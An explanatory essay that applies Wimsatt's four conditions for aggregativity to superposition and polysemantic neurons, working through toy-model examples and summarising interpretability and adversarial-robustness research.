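# Superposition, polysemanticity and aggregativity in neural representations

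## What would it take for a neural representation to be no more than the sum of its parts?

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers, represent each input as lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute, try to divide these lists into parts and find out what each part contributes. The obvious parts are the single numbers, or neurons. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more items of information than it has neurons.

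In the philosophy of science, a property of a whole is aggregative when it depends only on what the parts are like, not on how they are organised. The weight of a load of bricks is a standard example, since each brick adds its own weight wherever it lies. If a network's representations were aggregative, one could study the parts separately and add up the results. Whether they are depends on which parts and which property of the whole one considers, and on how much error one will accept.

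### Neurons, features and readouts

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes several weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a function called the nonlinearity. Training adjusts the weights but not this function. A common nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), so 3.2 stays 3.2 and −1.5 becomes 0.

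A neuron is one coordinate of a layer whose nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. The last clause matters. Without a nonlinearity, one could rotate the axes of the layer in any way one liked, let the weights of the next layer undo the rotation, and change nothing in the network's behaviour; the single coordinates would then have no special standing. ReLU ties the computation to particular axes, and this is the main reason for treating neurons as parts at all. (Modern language models also pass along vectors on which no such function acts. These have coordinates but, in this sense, no neurons.)

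A layer's activation vector lists the values that its neurons take on one input. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, one can picture this vector as an arrow in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the arrow reaches further in that direction when the feature is more strongly present.

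Suppose a layer has two neurons and the direction for French is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If a passage has the French feature at strength 5 and no other features, the activation vector is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). A later layer can recover the strength by multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the direction and adding the products: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Recovering a feature's value from the activation vector in this way is called a readout. Both neurons help represent French here, and neither value alone is enough to determine how French the passage is.

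If the first of these neurons also responds to legal documents, it is polysemantic; a monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature. Superposition is a property of a whole layer, which stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal. In a layer with two neurons, two features can have orthogonal directions and not interfere with each other's readouts, but a third feature's direction must overlap with at least one of the others. Superposition makes polysemantic neurons hard to avoid, but they can also occur without it, when a layer has no more features than neurons and the features' directions are not aligned with the neurons' axes.

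Much of this picture is still a working assumption. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as open questions whether linear directions and superposition together are the right way to understand computation in networks, and what fully explains superposition and polysemanticity. The list begins with the more basic problem of how to decompose a network into interpretable parts. To solve it, it helps to know what one could require of a good set of parts, and philosophers have a fairly exact answer.

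### Wimsatt's four conditions

The philosopher of science William Wimsatt approached the question through emergence. In *Aggregativity* (1997), he observed that most scientists regard a property of a system as emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. There is no obvious way to list all the forms that organisation can take, so it is easier to state when organisation makes no difference and to count every departure from that state as some degree or kind of emergence. Emergence in this sense does not rule out explanation.

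In its later and fuller version the account starts from a function. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, a paper that builds on the biologist Richard Levins's division of systems into those three kinds, writes the system property as

P(S) = F[p(s₁), p(s₂), …, p(sₘ)],

where s₁ to sₘ are the parts of the system S, p(s) stands for the relevant properties of a part, and F is the composition function that takes one from the parts to the whole. A choice of what counts as the parts is a decomposition. The property P is aggregative relative to a decomposition if it meets four conditions:

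1. Intersubstitution: P stays the same when one rearranges the parts, or exchanges any number of them for the same number of equivalent parts.
2. Size scaling: when one adds or removes parts, P stays the same in kind, and if it is a quantity only its value changes.
3. Reaggregation: P stays the same when one takes the system apart, regroups the pieces and puts them together again.
4. No interaction: the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing P. Wimsatt's own label for this condition is linearity.

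Intersubstitution is related to commutativity in algebra (a × b = b × a), and reaggregation to associativity. Wimsatt takes the four conditions to be separately necessary and jointly sufficient for aggregativity, though with some hesitation, because intersubstitution and reaggregation are closely connected, as are size scaling and no interaction. We should therefore not expect tests of the four conditions to give wholly independent results.

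His main illustration is a chain of amplifiers, each of which feeds its output to the next. The system property is the total gain, the factor by which the whole chain multiplies a signal. If the individual gains are 2, 4, 8 and 2, the total gain is their product, 128. Reordering the amplifiers doesn't change the total, so intersubstitution holds. Adding a fifth amplifier with a gain of 4 raises the total to 512, but the chain still has a gain, as size scaling requires. If the original four amplifiers are wired into two boxes, the first two in one and the last two in the other, the boxes have gains of 8 and 16. Their product is again 128, so reaggregation holds as well.

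The condition that the parts do not interact is harder to reconcile with the amplifier example. An amplifier with a gain of 8 adds far more to a signal that the others have already enlarged than to a small one, so the amplifiers seem to interact. Wimsatt concedes that the example seems to violate the condition, but answers that the exponent is what matters here. The four amplifiers contribute 1, 2, 3 and 1 doublings, which add up to 7, and the total gain is 2⁷, or 128. On this scale each amplifier adds a fixed amount whatever the others do. The decibel scale for loudness works in the same way. On Wimsatt's account, then, a property can be aggregative even if the original quantities multiply rather than add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* follows a narrower usage, on which aggregate properties are simple sums and everything else involves organisation.

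If we allow this kind of rescaling, whether parts interact depends partly on the scale used to measure the property, so the choice of scale needs a justification. Wimsatt's is that we care about the exponent for theoretical reasons, which is reasonable for loudness. It would be much less reasonable to try one scale after another until the interactions vanished. In other cases, no such adjustment is available. The four subunits of a haemoglobin molecule, for example, change how one another work, and together they take up and release oxygen more efficiently than four separate units would.

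### Mass, volume and some harder cases

Mass meets all four conditions under every decomposition tried so far. Mass (strictly, mass together with energy), momentum and net charge appear to stay the same however one rearranges and regroups the parts, and Wimsatt thinks this is why they have conservation laws.

Volume is not aggregative, though it seems so at first. When salt dissolves in water, the solution takes up less room than the salt and water did separately, because the particles of one affect how closely those of the other pack together. Wimsatt makes the stronger claim that the solution takes up less room than the water alone. That is too strong for ordinary table salt, but the weaker claim is enough to show that the parts interact.

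The table gives Wimsatt's verdicts for these properties and several others.

| System property | Intersubstitution | Size scaling | Reaggregation | No interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Volume | with restrictions | yes | yes | no |
| Critical mass of fissionable material | with restrictions | no | yes | no |
| Stability of a pile of rocks | only for exactly similar rocks | no | no | no |
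| Gain of ideal linear amplifiers in a chain | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gain of non-linear amplifiers in a chain | no | yes | probably not | yes |
| Gamete frequencies, with genes as parts | no | no | no | yes |
| Gamete frequencies, with chromosomes as parts | yes | no | no | yes |

Critical mass shows how size scaling can fail. Below a certain amount, adding uranium to a lump only makes it heavier. Past that amount, adding more starts a chain reaction, a qualitative change that can't be predicted just by summing the masses.

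Mass is the only natural property in this list that clearly meets all four conditions. The ideal amplifier chain also meets them, but Wimsatt offers it as an idealisation not found in nature. Full aggregativity is therefore a very demanding standard, and it would not be surprising if a neural network fell short of it. We can learn more by asking which conditions fail, by how much, and for which choice of parts.

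### The choice of parts

The last two rows of the table concern the same biological property, which is how often each type of gamete occurs in a population. A gamete is an egg or sperm cell, which carries one chromosome from each of the parent's pairs. For example, two genes may sit on the same chromosome, the first with variants A and a, and the second with variants B and b. In one population, half of the chromosomes carry A with B and the other half carry a with b. In a second population, half carry A with b and half carry a with B. Every variant has a frequency of one half in both populations, so a biologist cannot tell them apart by counting variants alone. But the first population produces only AB and ab gametes, and the second only Ab and aB, if we ignore the occasional exchange of segments between chromosomes.

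Intersubstitution fails when the parts are genes, because their arrangement matters, but it holds for whole chromosomes, at least in the classical model, because that arrangement is now inside the parts. Size scaling and reaggregation still fail for chromosomes, as they do for genes, so chromosomes are better parts for this property but not perfect ones. Wimsatt draws the general lesson that a property may be aggregative, or more nearly so, under one decomposition and not under another.

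The amplifiers show the reverse, that a coarse decomposition can hide organisation that a finer one exposes. Whole amplifiers can change places in the chain, but the resistors and capacitors inside them cannot, which is why engineers need circuit diagrams. Cutting a resistor at random also yields two pieces that do not work like the original.

Whether a neural representation is aggregative depends on what we count as its parts. The parts might be neurons or directions that run across many neurons, and the answer could differ between the two, as it does between genes and chromosomes. Investigators have a strong motive to look for the more aggregative choice, because it can greatly reduce the number of measurements they need. If a system has ten parts that can each be on or off, ten measurements describe their effects when the parts contribute independently, but there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases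 to examine when every combination can behave differently. Wimsatt expects scientists to keep trying decompositions until the four conditions hold as nearly as possible, and then to regard the resulting parts as the natural ones. He considers this a rational policy but warns that approximations made along the way can make a system look additive when it is not.

### The range over which the conditions hold

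The result for the amplifiers also depends on two assumptions that are easy to overlook. One is that they are connected in series. If the signal instead splits into two branches whose outputs are added, with gains of 2 and 4 on one branch and 8 and 2 on the other, the total gain is 2 × 4 + 8 × 2 = 24. Swapping the first amplifier of each branch changes the total to 8 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 36. One can still reorder the amplifiers within a branch, or swap the two whole branches, without changing the total, so intersubstitution holds in a restricted form. The unrestricted form held because of the series wiring, which is so common for amplifiers that nobody had counted it as part of the system's organisation.

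The other assumption is that every amplifier is exactly linear, multiplying faint and strong signals by the same factor. Real amplifiers do not respond to signals below a certain level, and they have a maximum output. Suppose one amplifier doubles its input but cannot put out more than 10 units, and another quadruples its input and has a limit of 100. An input of 1 comes out as 8 in either order. An input of 2 comes out as 16 if the doubling amplifier is first. If the doubling amplifier is last, it receives 8 and puts out 10 instead of 16. The order now affects the output, although the parts and the wiring are the same as before.

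ReLU has a similar shape at the low end, since it is flat for negative inputs and exactly linear for positive ones. A layer of ReLU neurons can be exactly linear over a set of inputs as long as no neuron's summed input changes sign, but it stops being linear as soon as one does.

Wimsatt's table somewhat surprisingly lists the non-linear chain as having no interaction, presumably because no amplifier alters how another one works and each merely receives a different signal. One could object that an amplifier's contribution to the total still depends on what the others have already done to the signal. This reading of interaction is more useful for networks because it suggests a measurement. One can remove two parts separately, record the change in the system property each time, and then remove both together. If the joint change equals the sum of the two separate changes, on a scale chosen beforehand,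 the parts do not interact for that property and that input.

### What to test in a network

The features an activation vector represents and the model's output are different system properties of a network. The represented features are those that readouts can recover from the vector, along with their strengths. A language model's output is a score for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

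A decomposition might do well for readouts and badly for outputs, or the reverse. The activation vector may represent a feature that no later layer uses, so removing the feature does not change the output. Two features may also each have a clean readout but combine in a complicated way in later layers, because each layer applies its own nonlinearity. Evidence about readouts is therefore weak evidence about outputs, and vice versa.

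Each property also needs a definition of what counts as a change. Under size scaling, represented features differ in kind if features appear or disappear, and in amount if readouts of the same features become weaker or noisier. For outputs, whether effects add again depends on the scale. A part that adds a fixed amount to one token's score multiplies that token's odds by a fixed factor, so the effects of two such parts add in scores and multiply in odds. Their effects on probability follow neither rule exactly, because a probability cannot rise above 1. Experimenters who report whether effects add therefore need to say which of these quantities they used.

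Few properties meet all four conditions exactly, so an approximate standard is more practical. Wimsatt allows for this by counting the system property as unchanged if it varies only within a tolerance of plus or minus ε. A property is near-aggregative, relative to a decomposition, if it meets the four conditions approximately, over a stated range and with a measured error. (Herbert Simon's better-known idea of a nearly decomposable system, whose parts interact more strongly within groups than between them, is related.) The pair of amplifiers with limited power illustrates this for intersubstitution. Their order makes no difference for inputs up to 1.25. At 1.3 the less favourable order gives 10 instead of 10.4, an error of about 4 per cent, and at 2 the error is over 37 per cent. The two are therefore interchangeable within a tolerance of 5 per cent for inputs up to 1.3, but not in general.

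## How does superposition make features interfere?

In superposition, some feature directions overlap, so one active feature changes the readouts of others. This interference is hard to measure in a large network because nobody has a list of the features it represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

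### The toy model

Each input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature has the value 0 with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The probability S is the sparsity. At S = 0.95, for example, each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs. The network compresses x into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then computes an estimate of the original list:

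x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the compressed space, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged, and multiplying h by it gives the readout of every feature along its own direction. The bias b adds a fixed number to each readout before the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

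L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over all features and inputs. The number Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. It stands in for the fact that some features help a real network with its task much more than others do.

The matrix WᵀW records how the features interfere. Its entry in row i and column j is Wᵢ · Wⱼ, the dot product of the two features' directions. A diagonal entry is the squared length of a feature's direction. It is 1 if the readout returns the feature at full strength and 0 if the network does not represent the feature. An off-diagonal entry measures how much one feature leaks into the readout of another. If the entry for features i and j is 0.1, feature j at strength 1 raises the readout of feature i by 0.1.

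### Why a linear model keeps only the top features

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU. It learned the m most important features, with orthogonal directions, and ignored the rest, however sparse the data were. They explain this by adapting an earlier analysis of linear networks, in which the loss behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs of different features. The sum on the left falls when the network represents more features, and the sum on the right grows when their directions overlap.

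A linear network with one dimension and two features of importance 1 has a loss of 1 if it keeps one feature and drops the other. If it stores them in opposite directions, as 1 and −1, the left-hand sum is 0 because both have full length, but the right-hand sum is 2 because each interferes with the other. Shortening both vectors can reduce the loss to 1 but no lower. The linear network therefore gains nothing by storing the extra feature, and the same holds for any number of features and dimensions.

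### What the ReLU and the bias filter out

The ReLU changes this result because it replaces negative readouts with zero. Suppose the directions are again 1 and −1, and only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. The readouts are 1 and −1, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0, the correct value for feature 2, which is inactive. Two features can now share one dimension without error as long as they are never active together. If both are active at strength 1, they cancel, and both readouts are 0.

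Positive overlaps need a negative bias as well. If feature 1 adds 0.1 to the readout of feature 2, a bias of −0.1 brings that readout back to 0. But the bias also lowers the readout when feature 2 is present. Training can offset most of this by making the direction of feature 2 slightly longer, but the bias still removes very weak occurrences of the feature along with the interference. It also fails to remove all the interference when several active features together add more than 0.1 to the readout.

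Sparsity determines how often the filter receives more than one active feature at once. Elhage and colleagues split the average loss by the number of active features. As sparsity approaches 1, inputs with at most one active feature account for nearly all of the loss. When exactly one feature is active, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, and a suitable bias removes the effect of small positive ones.

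The main runs used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was active on every input, the ReLU network behaved like the linear one. It represented the five most important features without overlap and output the average value for each of the other fifteen. As sparsity rose, it represented more features by arranging them in antipodal pairs, which point in exactly opposite directions. This began with the less important features, while the most important ones kept dimensions of their own. At high sparsity, all the features were in superposition, some overlaps had become positive, and negative biases had appeared. Runs with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave much the same result.

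A smaller run had five features in two dimensions. On dense data, the two most important features lay at right angles and the network did not represent the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, the four most important features formed two antipodal pairs. At 90 per cent, all five pointed to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon overlap by about 0.31, so each active feature leaks nearly a third of its strength into the readout of each neighbour. The bias helps offset this leakage.

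The compressed layer in these runs has no nonlinearity of its own, so strictly speaking it has dimensions but no neurons. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer, features tended to line up with single neurons on dense data, and more neurons became polysemantic as sparsity rose. Networks with 40 neurons also learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 sparse features, which suggests that networks can use superposition to compute with features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues are cautious about how much of this carries over to real networks, especially the neat geometry.

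### Three features in two neurons

One of the arrangements that appeared in the toy models is a triangle, and it is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features along the directions

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The figure 0.87 is rounded from 0.866, and each direction has length 1. A ReLU neuron can't produce the negative entries, so we can give these neurons a nonlinearity that leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips values outside that range. The readouts still end in a ReLU, and the bias is zero. Any two directions overlap by −0.5. For features 1 and 2, the overlap is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5.

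| Features present | Activation vector | Readouts before ReLU | Readouts after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.35) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the model recovers it exactly at any strength, because the feature pushes the other two readouts below zero and the ReLU sets them to zero. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each lowers the other's readout by 0.5, so the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). If feature 1 stays at strength 1 but feature 2 is at 0.4, feature 2's readout falls to −0.1, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the output no longer shows that feature 2 was active.

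The activation vector, by contrast, is the exact sum of the features' contributions in every row. For features 1 and 2, it is (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87). The error in that row arises when the readouts project this vector onto directions that overlap. A more elaborate readout could avoid the error by subtracting the lowest of the three pre-ReLU values from each and dividing by 1.5, which turns (0.5, 0.5, −1) into (1, 1, 0). This works unless all three features are active. The input (1, 1, 1) produces the same activation vector as an input with no features, so no readout can distinguish the two. In Wimsatt's terms, the features contribute to the activation vector without interacting, but they interfere with one another in the readouts.

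Nor would a better choice of directions help much. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known lower bound on overlaps. Among ν directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))).

For three directions in two dimensions, the lower bound on the largest overlap is 0.5, so the triangle already has the smallest overlap possible. When there are far more directions than dimensions, the bound approaches 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions, so wider layers allow much smaller overlaps.

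### How often features clash

With three features, the readout goes wrong only when two or more are active together. If each feature is active independently on 5 per cent of inputs, the chance that at least one is active is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3 per cent, and the chance that two or more are active is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent. So only about 5 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, and the code is fairly reliable. If each feature is instead active half of the time, those chances rise to 87.5 and 50 per cent. About 57 per cent of the inputs with any active feature then have more than one, which makes the code nearly useless.

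Real features are unlikely to be independent. Fur and ears, for example, tend to occur in the same pictures, so they would interfere more often than the calculation implies. In toy models with correlated features, Elhage and colleagues found that training tended to assign orthogonal directions to features that occur together, if there was room. The remaining interference was mostly between features that rarely occur together, where it does the least harm.

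In a large layer, many features are active at once even if each is rare. With 10,000 features, each active on 0.5 per cent of inputs, about 50 are active on a typical input. Interference is therefore constant, and its severity depends on the size of the overlaps between features. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap could be about 1/64, or 0.016. If 50 active features each have strength 1, and their overlaps with some other feature are positive or negative at random, they change its readout by roughly √50/64, or 0.11. If the overlaps all have the same sign, the change is 50/64, or 0.78. Interference can therefore be small on ordinary inputs but severe on an input where the overlaps align, whether by chance or because someone chose the input carefully.

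### Early evidence from trained networks

Researchers had evidence of polysemantic neurons in trained networks before the toy model. In the image classifier InceptionV1, some early-layer neurons respond to one thing, such as a curve, but researchers also found vision neurons that respond to unrelated kinds of input. They suspected that the network resolves the ambiguity by combining several neurons, and this idea developed into the superposition hypothesis. These observations don't prove the hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition.

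In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in language models using sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a feature from the values of only a few neurons. They probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For 21 compound terms, such as "social security", they searched for neurons that respond to the two words together but not to either word paired with a different one. Many neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases.

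Combining neurons removed most of the ambiguity. Three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security", and each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. These other phrases mostly differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. Two-word phrases suit superposition well because only one can end at any given position in a text, so two such features are never active at the same position. Neurons in the first quarter of the layers also tended to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, the same kind of filter that suppresses interference in the toy model.

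This is good evidence that neurons in the early layers jointly identify phrases. It is weaker evidence of superposition in the strict sense, since nobody counted a layer's features to show that they outnumber its neurons. A set of neurons can also predict a feature jointly because each represents one component of it. For example, neurons for living people, for women and for football players would together identify living female footballers. The unrelated phrases make that explanation less likely for "social security", but Gurnee and colleagues warn that probing alone often cannot rule it out.

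The same study found apparently monosemantic neurons, mostly in the middle layers. One responds to French text, and setting it to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French passages by 8 per cent on average but barely changed the loss on other text. Removing a single neuron in the largest model raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues could not rule out that such neurons also respond to something very rare.

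### Overlaps and scaling laws

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, computes its output scores for more than 128,000 tokens from vectors with 4,096 dimensions. Each token has its own direction, so if we count tokens as features, there is superposition at the output because there are more features than dimensions. This count doesn't show how many features the inner layers hold.

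Liu and colleagues ask whether these overlaps help explain scaling laws, the regular way in which a language model's loss falls as the model grows. They modified the toy model to control the degree of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights. With weak superposition, most of the loss came from features the network left out, so its dependence on the width m varied with how common the features were. With strong superposition, the network represented all the features and the loss came mainly from their overlaps. Typical overlaps are about 1/√m and the error depends on their square, so the loss fell roughly as 1/m, halving when the width doubled. This held for many different distributions of feature frequency, as long as no small group of features was much more common than the rest.

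Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with a predicted power of 1.

Directions chosen at random also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the overlap result shows that the token directions are well spread out, but not that training arranged them to limit interference. The loss result is consistent with the theory but only a weak test of it, because larger models in these families usually have more layers as well as wider ones, and Liu and colleagues accept that processing in those layers contributes to the loss. They also treat tokens as the features and examine only the final table of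 weights. Superposition may well be one cause of the scaling laws, but showing this would require varying superposition in a language model while keeping its size fixed. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the theory from model size to how loss falls during training.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would still classify it correctly, but a network gets it wrong. Interference may explain why such small changes work. An attacker can slightly activate many features whose leaks into one readout all have the same sign, so the leaks add up. Matching the signs in this way makes the difference between 0.11 and 0.78 in the calculation above.

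Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy models by changing inputs by up to 10 per cent of the average input's size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with a stronger attack on 30 models, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, apart from a marked dip when the features formed antipodal pairs, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. Gorton and Lewis also trained models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This made the models more robust and reduced superposition, which is evidence that superposition and vulnerability influence each other, at least in toy models.

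For real networks, Gorton and Lewis had only half of this evidence, because no method exists for changing superposition directly. They compared versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that had received different amounts of training against attacks. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but training against attacks might also make the activation vectors easier to reconstruct by simplifying them in some other way, such as confining them to fewer dimensions. A strong attack also raised the average number of active learned directions in the last stage of the classifier from 126 to 351. This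 would be expected if attacks work through many small interference effects, though it doesn't show that those effects cause the misclassification.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the mechanism more closely in small networks that identify the class with the most evidence in their input. They calculated from the overlaps between features which change to the input should do the most damage. The changes found by a standard attack method pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of between 0.92 and 0.97. When each class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks in 98 per cent of cases when the training data led the networks to arrange their features similarly, but in only 5 per cent when the arrangements were unrelated.

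They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the final classification. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the altered pixels pushed the score of every class and compared this with what the overlaps between class directions predict. They excluded the original class and the attacker's target because including them would have inflated the agreement. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The narrow layer had also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 89 to 59 per cent. In models without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimensions of the activation vectors from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

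These experiments show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary. In the classifiers with the most room, overlaps between classes predicted little about the attacks. But the main experiments covered only class directions at the final layer, so interference among features in earlier layers may matter more than these results suggest.

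## Can neurons be swapped, removed or regrouped without changing what is represented?

Interference is a relation between features, but the obvious parts of a layer are its neurons. Whether each neuron's contribution stays the same whatever the other neurons do is a separate question. Wimsatt's four conditions provide tests for this, and the three-feature code is small enough to test by hand. The system property here is the set of represented features rather than the model's output.

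Nobody appears to have published work applying the four conditions to superposition, so the analysis below is new and no one else has checked it yet. Doubts about treating neurons as a network's parts are more common. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes that neurons and other obvious components often don't match functional roles, so researchers look for more distributed parts. It adds that this search may rest on unexamined assumptions about what makes a good explanation.

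### Moving a neuron's value between inputs

Suppose input A contains only feature 1 and input B only feature 2, each at strength 1. In the three-feature code, A produces the activation vector (1, 0) and B produces (−0.5, 0.87). We can swap neuron 1's values between the two inputs, leave neuron 2 unchanged, and apply the usual readouts to the resulting vectors.

| Neuron 1 from | Neuron 2 from | Activation vector | Readouts after ReLU |
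|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | B | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 1, 0) |
| A | B | (1, 0.87) | (1, 0.25, 0) |
| B | A | (−0.5, 0) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the third row, feature 2's readout is 1 × (−0.5) + 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.25, a strength it had in neither input. In the last row, feature 3 appears at 0.25, although neither input contained it.

In a layer that instead has three neurons, one for each feature, input A produces (1, 0, 0) and input B produces (0, 1, 0). Swapping neuron 1's values between the inputs gives (0, 0, 0) for A and (1, 1, 0) for B, which moves feature 1 from A to B and changes nothing else. Whichever neurons one swaps this way, every feature ends up with a strength it had in one of the two inputs, and the two inputs together contain the same features as before.

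The difference comes from how much of a feature each neuron carries. If a feature's direction has length 1 and its entry for some neuron is a, that neuron takes the value a when the feature is present at strength 1. The readout multiplies this value by a again, so the neuron contributes a² to the reading, and these squares add up to 1 across all neurons. In the three-feature code, neuron 1 carries 0.25 of feature 2 and neuron 2 carries 0.75. Moving one neuron's value therefore moves only a fraction of the feature, unless the feature's direction lies along that neuron's axis.

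In a large layer, a feature may spread over many more neurons. If 100 neurons carry equal shares, exchanging one moves 1 per cent of the feature, well within a tolerance of 5 per cent, but exchanging 50 moves half of it. Single neurons in such a layer are nearly interchangeable only because each carries so little of the feature, which is also why an investigator would learn very little about the feature by studying one of them.

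The three-feature code still fails with the more elaborate readout from the earlier example, which subtracts the lowest value and rescales. That readout recovers both A and B exactly, but it gives (1.5, 1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for the two mixed vectors. The false reading of feature 3 is twice as large as with the simple readout. The problem therefore comes from how the neurons share the features, not from the simple readout.

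### Which exchanges count

One could object that neurons are always interchangeable. If a layer applies the same nonlinearity to every neuron, we can swap two neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the function the network computes. We can reorder the neurons in this way even though the nonlinearity prevents us from rotating the axes freely.

Swapping two neurons along with their weights does not show that intersubstitution holds. A neuron's weights give it its place in the network, and without them it is just another copy of the nonlinearity. If the weights move with the neuron, only the numbering changes, and neither neuron takes the other's place. In the three-feature code, this exchange turns the directions into (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5), which have the same overlaps as before and cause the same interference. Every network of this type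 has this symmetry, so it cannot be used to distinguish a layer with superposition from one without. An informative test has to change the neurons' values while keeping the readouts fixed.

That requirement could be too strict. With the readouts fixed, exchanging the values of two different neurons changes what a layer represents even when it has one neuron per feature. If neuron 1 represents French and neuron 2 represents legal documents, the exchange turns the representation of a French recipe into that of an English contract. If this counted as a failure, practically no useful layer would pass, and we could learn nothing about superposition from the condition.

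But Wimsatt requires invariance only when we swap parts within "a relevant equivalence class", such as the exactly similar rocks in a pile. Neurons that represent different features are not equivalent in this sense. A single neuron's values on two inputs are much better candidates for equivalence, because they have the same source and the same readouts use them.

The values of neuron 1 on inputs A and B, 1 and −0.5, are arguably not equivalent either, so a better test uses two inputs that contain feature 1 at the same strength. Input A again contains only feature 1, and a third input, C, contains features 1 and 2, all at strength 1. In the layer with one neuron per feature, neuron 1 has the value 1 on both inputs, so exchanging its values changes nothing, as intersubstitution strictly requires. In the three-feature code, neuron 1 has the value 1 on A but only 0.5 on C, because feature 2 lowers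 it. Moving A's value into C changes the readouts of C from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (1, 0.25, 0). No single value of neuron 1 corresponds to feature 1 at full strength, so there is no class of equivalent values to exchange.

Groups of neurons may do better than single ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a layer of 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 sparse features. When training minimised the usual squared error, the network computed the function for half of the features and ignored the rest. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more, the features shared neurons, with each feature using between 5 and 7 neurons and each neuron contributing to between 10 and 12 features.

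The experimenters then moved the activation pattern of one feature onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the second feature became the strongest output. So a whole group of neurons can take over a role, even though a single neuron carries perhaps a sixth of it. But this result concerns only the strongest output, so it does not rule out smaller false readings like those in the three-feature code. It also comes from a small network with a simple task.

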